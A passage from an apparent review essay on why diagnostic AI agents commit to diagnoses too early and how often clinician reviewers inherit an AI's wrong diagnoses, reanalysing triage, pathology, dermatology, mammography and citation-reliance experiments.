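The models could apply the scale fairly well to a structured record. They did much worse in conversation, and reading the other 16 or so turns did not help. The two Qwen models got significantly worse between the first and last checkpoints, and the other four showed no clear change.

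### When each group committed

In a separate test, models and clinicians could either assign a level at a checkpoint or wait for the next one. By the halfway checkpoint, the models had assigned a level in 68–89% of conversations, depending on the model. The three clinicians, who read 50 of the simulated conversations, mostly waited for the later checkpoints.

On those 50 conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the reference level was 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. (The abstract gives 0.929 as the highest figure, but the detailed results list 0.943.) The best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.295, and the two smallest models were close to chance.

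Scores based on 50 conversations are imprecise. On the 50 that clinicians wrote, for example, the confidence interval for Gemma-4-31B's final score ran from about 0.37 to 0.83. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.295 and 0.887.

There are better reasons to be cautious about its size. Srirag and colleagues call the clinicians experts, but one had two years of emergency experience, one had a year and one had three months. Their near-perfect agreement is surprising, since real triage nurses sometimes assign the wrong level. The software generated each conversation from a case with a known level, so it may have produced patients who fit their levels unusually neatly. That would make the clinicians look more accurate than they are, although it wouldn't explain why the models missed the same cues. The models also did better on conversations that clinicians wrote, scoring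 0.48–0.63 by the end, and Srirag and colleagues report no comparison with clinicians on those.

The clinicians also worked in easy conditions. They had no patients waiting, could take as long as they liked, and had instructions to defer if they weren't yet confident. The experiment shows that clinicians can wait for evidence and use it, but not how often they do so on a busy shift. The veterans' hospital records, in which doctors tested less for embolism after a nurse mentioned heart failure, are better evidence about that.

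The models had reasoning mode off. When Srirag and colleagues repeated the forced-choice test with it on, most scores on the simulated conversations fell. This fits with Feng and colleagues' finding that reasoning mode made agents submit earlier, but neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Early commitment explains little of the gap between models and clinicians. Even when models had to read everything before giving a final answer, the best score across the 425 simulated conversations was 0.46. Blocking early submissions helped the agents in Feng and colleagues' loop because they had been stopping before the useful evidence arrived. The triage models received the useful evidence but gained nothing from it.

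### What the models did with later turns

Srirag and colleagues deleted and reordered parts of the simulated conversations to find out which turns mattered. Removing the first half of the turns after the chief complaint changed final agreement by no more than about 0.01. Removing the opening four turns mattered more at the first checkpoint, where it lowered agreement by 0.03 to 0.21. They conclude from this that the models anchor on the chief complaint.

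The full results support a weaker conclusion. By the end of the conversation, deleting the complaint significantly lowered agreement for only three of the six models, and by less than 0.1. For GPT-5.5, the effect was not statistically significant at any checkpoint. Neither moving the complaint to the end nor shuffling the turns significantly changed any model's final score. If a model overweighted whatever came first, reordering should affect its answers, though changes to individual patients' levels could cancel out in the overall score. The models also had no earlier answer to repeat, because the prompt at each checkpoint contained only the instructions and the transcript so far.

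A simpler reading is that the models got roughly the same information from any large part of the conversation. The larger models, at least, scored fairly similarly when given the complaint alone, the rest of the conversation alone, or both. This is plausible because later turns often reveal the complaint. When Srirag and colleagues asked the models to infer the complaint from those turns, the inferred versions were fairly close to the original (0.57–0.77 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical).

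The models could also find warning signs in the later turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags in the simulated level 1 conversations and 1.8 in the level 5 ones. Yet all six models rated many level 1 patients as less urgent than they were, and their answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. Srirag and colleagues call this a failure to integrate evidence that the models can extract. This describes the results well, although finding red flags when asked is easier than noticing them while doing something else.

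Srirag and colleagues also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct level. On the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first checkpoint and the last in all four open-weight models. The probability of the correct level therefore typically fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value, depending on the model. The researchers infer that the extra evidence moved the models away from the truth.

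However, giving each level a 20% probability would produce a surprisal of only 1.61. Gemma-4-31B, the model with the best agreement, averaged 10.27 by the end, so it must often have given almost all the probability to a wrong level. The rise in surprisal may therefore come largely from models giving more probability to wrong levels they had already chosen, which would also explain why agreement barely changed.

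### Proposed causes in models

Clinicians may settle on a diagnosis too early because they don't know the right disease well enough, or because they are tired or short of time. Researchers still disagree about how much to blame gaps in knowledge or habits of thought. Fatigue and interruptions can't affect a language model. Ignorance is also a poor general explanation for its early answers, because the models in Feng and colleagues' loop often favoured the correct diagnosis once they had enough evidence.

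One proposed cause is training on complete cases. Medical exam questions and published case reports usually supply everything needed for an answer, so a model may learn to treat whatever information it has as enough. This is consistent with the gap between scores on whole records and on unfolding conversations, which could also have other causes. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same cases with the same reward, showing one copy each case all at once and the other each case in stages. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes training on problems revealed over several turns, but it also adds a reward for abstaining, so it can't isolate the effect of complete cases.

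There is better evidence that rewards matter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out the theory. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering, so it should guess even when p is 5%. If a wrong answer instead lost 3 points, answering would score p − 3(1 − p) on average, and guessing would beat abstaining only when p is above 75%.

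In experiments, changing a model's reward has changed its behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B with full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model, which had rarely abstained before, then abstained on 55.2% of questions in one factual dataset and 27.5% in a harder scientific one, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, across several models, that adjusting the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between correct and incorrect answers.

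These experiments are good evidence that rewards can make a model more or less willing to answer. They don't prove that ordinary training caused early diagnosis, and abstaining from a factual question is different from waiting for a scan. Rewards for answering also can't fully explain the models' behavior, because some of the larger models in Feng and colleagues' loop often reached the end of a case without giving a diagnosis. Instructions matter too, since Handler and colleagues reduced inappropriate answers with a safety prompt and no retraining.

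In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about conversations in which a user reveals a request bit by bit. They regard an early guess as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. Their remedy is a second model that rewrites the user's scattered messages as one clear instruction. This substantially improved performance, but it left the trained model unchanged, so it doesn't test whether training caused the early guesses. The argument also fits medicine imperfectly, because it mainly concerns models misunderstanding what a user wants, whereas a diagnostic agent is told to find the disease and lacks only the findings.

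### Decline over many turns

Liu and colleagues were responding to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which tested 15 models on programming, arithmetic, summarising and other non-medical tasks. Laban and Hayashi split each instruction into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the full instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces together as a list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

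Most of the fall in performance came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared the better runs with the worse ones. The better runs were only 16% worse over several turns, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled. The models often attempted a full solution too soon, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier attempts.

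In a further test, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the simulated user gave the last piece of information and then restated everything in a single message. This comes close to isolating the harm done by the earlier conversation.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces at once, no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
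| One piece per turn, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the pieces recovered about half of the loss. The models then had the same information as in the first row, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from what preceded the final message. Earlier wrong attempts are the most likely cause, although the conversation was also longer. This is good experimental evidence that models are misled by their own history, at least models from 2024.

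The influence of a model's own earlier answers can't explain the triage results, because those models only read a transcript that contained none of their answers, and they still gained nothing from the later turns. A loss over several turns isn't inevitable either, since GPT-5-mini showed almost none in Fang and colleagues' medical benchmark when the question came last.

Experiments support two of the four proposed causes, rewards and a misleading conversation history. Training on complete cases remains a reasonable guess. Failure to integrate evidence is a well-documented behaviour, but the term mostly describes the problem rather than explaining it, and Srirag and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings to find out why it happens.

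### Looking inside an agent

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, examined an agent's internal states, though the agent was not a medical one. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching for documents, and ran each question ten times. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes while processing text, and compared these states across the ten runs. Similar hidden states at the same step might mean that the agent had settled on an approach.

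Runs with more similar hidden states at step 4 also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern. But the runs had often retrieved similar documents, and document similarity predicted consistency better (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the documents' full text, the association with hidden states disappeared. On hard questions, the association was almost absent even before that control.

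If ten doctors see the same X-ray and all start thinking about pneumonia, they may have closed too early, or the X-ray may clearly show pneumonia. We can't tell which from their agreement. The same problem arises with the agents, whose hidden states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right.

Mehta and Datta also told the agent at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its behaviour was 28% less variable than when they added neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. They say their measure detects stability and can't establish that a commitment was premature. To establish that, researchers would need to see an agent receive evidence that should change its answer and fail to use it. The measure might still help find unstable cases that deserve more runs or a human check, but the agent's answer in a stable case could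 be just as wrong.

### Separating confidence from the decision to answer

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats many failures of language models as miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and uses premature closure as an example. A model may be too confident in a wrong diagnosis, favour common diseases too heavily over other plausible ones, or misjudge whether answering is better than asking a question or abstaining.

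Separating a model's confidence from its actions helps identify what needs correcting. If a model gives pneumonia a probability of only 40% and submits it anyway, the fault is in its rule for when to answer, not in its confidence. Hu and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of cases, one answerable and one missing essential information, and recording both the model's confidence and its choice. Most of the experiments on early submission would be easier to interpret if they had done this.

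The framework doesn't identify causes; Hu and colleagues call it "diagnostic rather than causal". Accurate confidence alone also isn't enough to prevent premature closure, because an agent has to judge how useful another test would be. In the embolism example, an agent could be rightly 90% confident of heart failure before any examination and still need to make that judgment.

### Where the likeness ends

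Agents and clinicians fail in some of the same ways. Both commit to a diagnosis on partial evidence, and a conspicuous finding can mislead both models and medical students, whether it appears early or late in a case.

Clinicians and models differed most clearly in how they used later evidence. When they had time to read, the three clinicians waited and reached nearly the right level of urgency almost every time, while the models gained little or nothing from the same later turns. The models' mistakes were also unusually alike. On the simulated conversations, the average agreement between pairs of models was 0.71 to 0.73, far above any model's agreement with the reference level. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's error, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the first is right.

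The same wrong answer can need different remedies because the causes differ. More time may help a rushed doctor, but not one who doesn't know how the disease presents. Making an agent wait helps if it stopped before the decisive finding, but waiting would not have helped the triage models, which scored just as badly after reading the whole conversation but did much better with a structured record.

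## Do reviewers repeat an agent's wrong diagnosis?

An agent's wrong diagnosis harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and the reviewer's job is to prevent that. Reviewers often approve wrong diagnoses, but in some of those cases they would have made the same mistake without the agent. To measure how often the agent misled them, researchers need to know what the reviewers would have diagnosed alone.

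Automation bias was a concern before language models. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In medicine, it has been a problem for years with software that interprets ECGs. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. These figures are worrying, but we can't tell from them how many of the clinicians would have misread the same ECG without the software.

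### Counting inherited errors

Suppose an agent gets 20 cases wrong. A reviewer working alone would get 12 of them right, but after seeing the agent's answers gets only 5 right. If all 15 final errors repeat the agent's diagnosis, the reviewer has agreed with a wrong agent 75% of the time. That rate overstates the reviewer's deference. The reviewer would have got 8 of the 20 cases wrong anyway, so only the other 7 errors are inherited from the agent.

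This count assumes that the agent's answer never helped with those 8 cases. A wrong answer can help, for instance by being so implausible that the reviewer takes a second look and finds the right one. Call such cases rescued. Then, if every lost case repeats the agent's diagnosis,

inherited errors = right alone − right after seeing the answer + rescued

If the reviewer corrected 2 of the 8, only 3 of the 5 cases that ended up right would come from the original 12, so the reviewer would inherit 9 errors instead of 7.

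The 7 inherited errors are 35% of the agent's 20 mistakes, but 58% of the 12 mistakes on cases that the reviewer would have diagnosed correctly alone. The second percentage is the better measure of deference. To calculate either, an experimenter must have each reviewer diagnose the cases both with and without the agent, or randomly assign some reviewers to work alone.

### Lung slides and skin lesions

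*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the first of these designs to test PulmoFoundation, an AI model that classifies microscope slides of lung tissue. The model isn't a diagnostic agent, but the pathologists using it could accept or overrule its answer, much like an agent's reviewers. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the model's answer and once without, four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved.

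The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those (77.5%). But a pathologist was wrong with the model and right without it in only 32 cases, or 0.6% of all assisted readings.

Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The 93 matching diagnoses are 77.5% of the model's errors but only 1.8% of all assisted readings, because the model was rarely wrong. In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist was also wrong without the model. That leaves 12 inherited errors, which are 10% of the model's errors and 0.2% of all readings. In the other 20 readings in the 0.6%, the pathologist was wrong even though the model was right, so those errors can't be inherited.

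The 77.5% would be a poor measure of copying even without this overlap. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, so a pathologist who got a case wrong when the model was also wrong had to match it, even without looking at its answer. The fourth task was to identify the organ where a tumour had started, from five options, and 48 of the 49 wrong final diagnoses matched the model's. In 45 of those 48, the pathologist had also been wrong unaided, but the counts don't show how many chose the same wrong organ both times and how many switched from a different wrong organ to the model's. Such a switch doesn't lower accuracy, but it could change the treatment.

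An earlier experiment on skin lesions allows the same calculation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, reanalysed the diagnoses of 109 clinicians who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The clinicians judged each lesion first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's answer and explanation. The table covers only the readings in which the AI was wrong.

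| | Invented example | Lung slides | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings with a wrong AI | 20 | 120 | 296 |
| Right alone, wrong with the AI | 7 | 12 | 64 |
| Right both times | 5 | 22 | 82 |
| Wrong both times | 8 | 82 | 131 |
| Wrong alone, right with the AI | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Right diagnoses lost | 58% | 35% | 44% |

In both experiments, clinicians would have got most of the misdiagnosed cases wrong even without the AI. But clinicians who had the right diagnosis abandoned it more than a third of the time when the AI's answer contradicted it, which is a serious weakness in reviewers who are meant to catch the AI's mistakes.

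The clinicians also often ignored correct advice. When they were wrong without the AI and the AI was right, they ended up right in 59% of lung slide readings and 55% of skin lesion readings. For skin lesions, they accepted correct advice only slightly more often than they gave in to wrong advice (55% against 44%).

### How far to trust the counts

Some of these changes would have happened without AI, because people don't always give the same answer to a hard case twice. In the skin experiment, clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis in 58 of 853 readings (6.8%) even though the AI agreed with it. Random changes should move as many cases from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the net loss is a more cautious measure than the number of lost diagnoses. On the lung slides the model got wrong, the number of correct diagnoses fell from 34 without the model to 26 with it, a net loss of 8. On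 the skin lesions the AI got wrong, it fell from 146 to 101, a net loss of 45.

Another problem could bias the count in the opposite direction. Half of the pathologists read the slides with the model first and without it four weeks later. If they remembered a wrong answer from the model, they might have repeated it in the "unaided" reading, and the count would then treat an inherited error as their own. Guo and colleagues found a similar overall benefit when they used only each pathologist's first reading of a case, but there are so few errors that analyzing the harm in the same way would tell us little.

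The 120 readings also seem to come from only 15 cases, since each task's count is a multiple of eight, as it would be if all eight pathologists saw the same wrong answer. These cases were hard for the pathologists too. Working alone, they were right in 28% of those readings, compared with 83% overall. They had few correct diagnoses to lose, which largely explains why the model's wrong answers did so little harm. If an agent made mistakes on cases its reviewer found easy, more correct diagnoses would be at risk, although the reviewer might also notice the mistakes more quickly.

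How often an AI leads to inherited errors depends on three rates:

inherited errors per case = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer right alone, if AI wrong) × P(reviewer gives in)

For the lung slides this is 2.3% × 28.3% × 35.3%, or about 0.2%. For the skin lesions it is 19.6% × 49.3% × 43.8%, or about 4.2%. The skin result is more than 18 times higher, mainly because that AI was wrong more than eight times as often. The low rate of harm in the lung trial therefore depends largely on the model's accuracy, and we shouldn't expect the same from a diagnostic agent that gets one case in ten wrong, let alone one in two. If an agent got one case in ten wrong and the other two rates matched the skin experiment, about 2.2% of all cases would end in an inherited error.

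An AI that helps most clinicians can also make the best ones worse. In the skin experiment, the 15 clinicians who were more accurate than the AI made 26 wrong diagnoses out of 205 without its advice and 38 with it. The 20 weakest clinicians improved, from 145 wrong diagnoses out of 272 to 99. Part of both changes may be chance, since people picked for very high or very low scores tend to score closer to average next time. But deferring to the AI is still riskier for a clinician who is more accurate than it is.

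*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* reports a similar pattern among physicians who used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to help classify fatty deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With its help, junior physicians made far fewer errors of the most common kind, but 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a sign of automation bias. It may well be, but the lung trial gives reason for caution because 20 of its 32 losses occurred when the AI was right.

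### Planting errors in the advice

An AI may make very few mistakes on its own, so researchers can plant mistakes to study. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult conventional reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

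Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in then scored each answer on its differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
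|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The trial's registration, as listed by MedPath, gives 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one, so the second row is not simply the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly.

These averages appear to cover all six vignettes, including the three for which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the three with planted errors, where the gap in reasoning scores must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

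However, the trial can't show how many errors physicians inherited from ChatGPT, because it had no group working without it. Suppose physicians would score 65% alone on the three altered vignettes and 85% with sound advice. Physicians who spotted and ignored every planted error would still score 20 points below the group with sound advice. Part of the 14-point difference could therefore come from the lack of sound advice rather than from inherited errors.

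There is some reason to think that the missing help does not explain the whole 14-point difference. Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, so access to a good model barely helped them. But Goh and colleagues suspected that poor prompting was part of the reason, and Qazi's physicians may have been helped more because they received ready-made recommendations. The planted errors very likely misled some physicians, but the 14-point difference does not measure how much harm the errors did.

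The trial also can't show whether AI training works, though it will often be read that way. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained comparison group. The course may have halved the effect or done nothing. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, added a prompt meant to make similarly trained physicians more careful.

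Trials with planted errors are a good way to test whether reviewers can be misled, but they may exaggerate how often a real agent would mislead them. The lung model's mistakes fell mostly on cases that pathologists also found hard. An experimenter can plant an error in a case that most physicians would get right alone, so more reviewers could be led away from a correct diagnosis.

### The mammogram experiment and its successors

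In the best-known experiment with planted errors, Dratsch and colleagues (2023, summarised by Sánchez) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

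| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This comparison is also between right and wrong advice, but the lack of correct advice does not explain such large drops well. Moderately experienced radiologists are very unlikely to rate only a quarter of mammograms correctly on their own, so many of the errors must have come from the AI's suggestions. The size of the effect is less certain, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the ratings did not affect any patient's care.

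Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by contrast, describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. Experience seems to help in both this experiment and Dratsch and colleagues', though even the most experienced readers in the latter were still wrong more than half the time.

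A reviewer who defers to an agent may be treating its opinion as doctors already treat a colleague's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. The advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Similarly, in the veterans' hospital records, doctors tested less for embolism after a nurse's note had mentioned heart failure.

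Reviewers can also miss a finding because the AI missed it. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The experiment was small and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. But it tested the readers without the AI as well, which the planted-error studies did not do. It is also the closest of these experiments to reviewing an agent that has closed a case too early, because the AI left out the cancers rather than showing the readers something false.

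### When the outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn to distrust a bad AI once they see how its patients fare. Across two online experiments, 223 people who reported working as physicians took part. The task was about treatment, not diagnosis. Participants imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development.

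In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

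| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |

After evidence from 60 patients contradicted the AI's labels, the physicians still thought the drug worked better in the patients labelled highly sensitive. They mostly overestimated the drug's effectiveness in that group, which they treated most, and their rating for the other group was almost exactly right. They also rated the AI as fairly reliable, at 3.65 out of 5.

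The physicians' own treatment decisions made the evidence less clear than it sounds. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover overall (0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20%), compared with about 48% of the others (0.557 × 70% + 0.443 × 20%). A physician who kept a rough tally of recoveries in each group would think the AI's labels were correct. To discover that they weren't, the physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. In the "highly sensitive" group, the average physician left only about three of the 30 patients untreated, which is too few to judge how patients do without the drug.

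Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias, confirmation bias and an illusion of cause and effect may be involved. Physicians would believe the label, treat patients according to it, and then credit the drug with the many recoveries that follow. The correlations fit part of this explanation. Among patients labelled as having low sensitivity, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective (r = 0.40). In the other group, the association was weak and not statistically significant. Physicians' general attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how they used the drug.

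In the second experiment, the drug didn't work for anyone. The physicians again generally trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

These results are good evidence that physicians can keep believing a false label despite contrary outcomes, because the label was the only difference between the two groups of patients. The setting was artificial because the physicians knew nothing else about each patient, so they had little reason to override the label before they saw outcomes. A real doctor would notice other things about the patient. But the physicians did see outcomes, while a real reviewer may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. The same problem exists in diagnosis. If an agent says "heart failure" and the reviewer therefore orders no scan for a clot, the absence of a clot in the record will look like confirmation.

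The physicians in these experiments could see the AI's labels throughout. Vicente and Matute (2023) had earlier tested whether a bias persists after the AI is removed, and Vinas and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people correct an AI's mistakes too little. Whether the bias persists matters to hospitals because a lasting inherited error would also affect patients the agent never assessed. For researchers counting inherited errors, the safest comparison is with people who have never used that AI, since a reader who has learned from a faulty AI no longer fairly represents a reader working alone.

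### A trial that found no change in doctors' notes

The strongest evidence against widespread deference seems to come from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It runs on a small version of GPT-4 and writes a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

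Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who hadn't used it.

Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that the specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions. They drew a random sample of 876 clinical notes, 576 from patients who had used PreA and 300 from patients who hadn't, and trained a classifier on two-thirds of them to tell the two kinds apart. On the remaining notes, its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57. Flipping a coin for each note would score about the same on this mix of notes. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments also showed no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against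 direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

The classifier result is decent evidence that doctors weren't pasting the chatbot's text into their notes, but much weaker evidence that they didn't inherit its errors. Suppose PreA suggests acid reflux for a patient who has angina, and the specialist agrees. The note then looks like any other note about reflux, and plenty of patients in the control group have reflux too. The classifier couldn't detect that the diagnosis was wrong for this patient, because nobody had established what the patients really had.

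The comparison of diagnoses had the same limitation. It compared only the number of diagnoses in each note, so a specialist who wrote "reflux" instead of "angina" would have the same count.

Inherited errors might also have been too rare to detect. At the lung trial's rate of 0.2%, the 576 notes from PreA patients would contain about one. At the skin experiment's rate of 4.2%, they would contain about 24, spread over 24 medical disciplines. A classifier could easily miss even those.

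Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. They probably wouldn't have valued the suggestions if these had never affected their thinking. The influence may have been mostly good, but the test of the notes would have missed good influence as well as bad.

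PreA's reports and the specialists' notes also agreed closely. The diagnoses matched in 66.7% of cases under a generous definition that counted any specialist diagnosis among the accepted alternatives as a match. They disagreed in no more than 5.7%, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Among notes that recorded a diagnosis, agreement was therefore at least 92%. This could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that the specialists followed it, or that the definition was easy to satisfy. The blank notes also make the agreement hard to interpret, because a specialist who simply accepted the chatbot's report might have seen little need to write anything.

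Tao and colleagues also deliberately made the report difficult to copy into the record by having specialists read it on the patient's phone before the consultation. The specialists then met the patient and took their own history, however briefly. This is very different from opening a record where the agent's diagnosis is already filled in, with a button to approve it.

A better test would have the chatbot interview every patient but show its report to only half of the specialists. Researchers could then compare how often each group's diagnoses matched the report. Any extra agreement among the specialists who saw it would be due to the report. Researchers would also need to follow up with the patients to distinguish the errors the report caused from those it prevented.

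## What makes a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis?

Clinicians in the lung-slide and skin-lesion experiments often gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. How often this happens probably depends on what the agent shows alongside its answer, and perhaps on how rushed and experienced the reviewer is. Legal risk may also matter, because a doctor who overrules an AI may later have to justify the decision in court.

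### Citations that seem to support the answer

Developers attach sources to a model's answers partly so that clinicians can check the answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with such sources. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. The version physicians used ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025.

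Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. At most 17 of those 23 errors were inherited from CORA, because CORA was right in the other six cases.

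Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how well physicians handled disagreement. *Relative AI reliance* covers questions that the physician first got wrong and CORA got right, and is the share on which the physician switched to CORA's answer. *Relative self-reliance* covers questions that the physician first got right and CORA got wrong, and is the share on which the physician kept the right answer. The first measures adoption of correct advice and the second measures resistance to incorrect advice. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, and these physicians scored about 64% and 65%. The averages hide a large difference:

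| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

However, we can't conclude that adding a citation cuts resistance from 92% to 35%, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations. All 46 physicians saw them, and the columns depend on ratings each physician gave after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. One who knew the subject well may have both noticed that a passage was weak and kept the right answer. The 35% is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%), since the second row includes only 48 decisions. Some effect is still plausible, because in earlier work that Chanda and colleagues cite, people without expertise reported more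 trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

### When the trade-off pays

Suppose for now that the citations do cause the whole difference. Whether they help then depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with the reviewer. Take 100 disagreements in which one side is right, and let *a* be the number in which that side is the agent:

correct final answers = a × adoption + (100 − a) × resistance

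If the agent is right in 80 of 100 cases, reviewers end up right in about 46 without a supportive citation (80 × 0.34 + 20 × 0.92). With one, they end up right in about 69 (80 × 0.77 + 20 × 0.35).

| Agent right in | Final answers correct, no supportive citation | Final answers correct, supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 46 | 69 |
| 57 of 100 | 59 | 59 |
| 50 of 100 | 63 | 56 |
| 20 of 100 | 80 | 43 |

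The break-even point is about 57, because a supportive citation adds 43 points of adoption and removes 57 points of resistance. This figure is rough, since varying the 35% across its confidence interval moves it between about 48 and 64.

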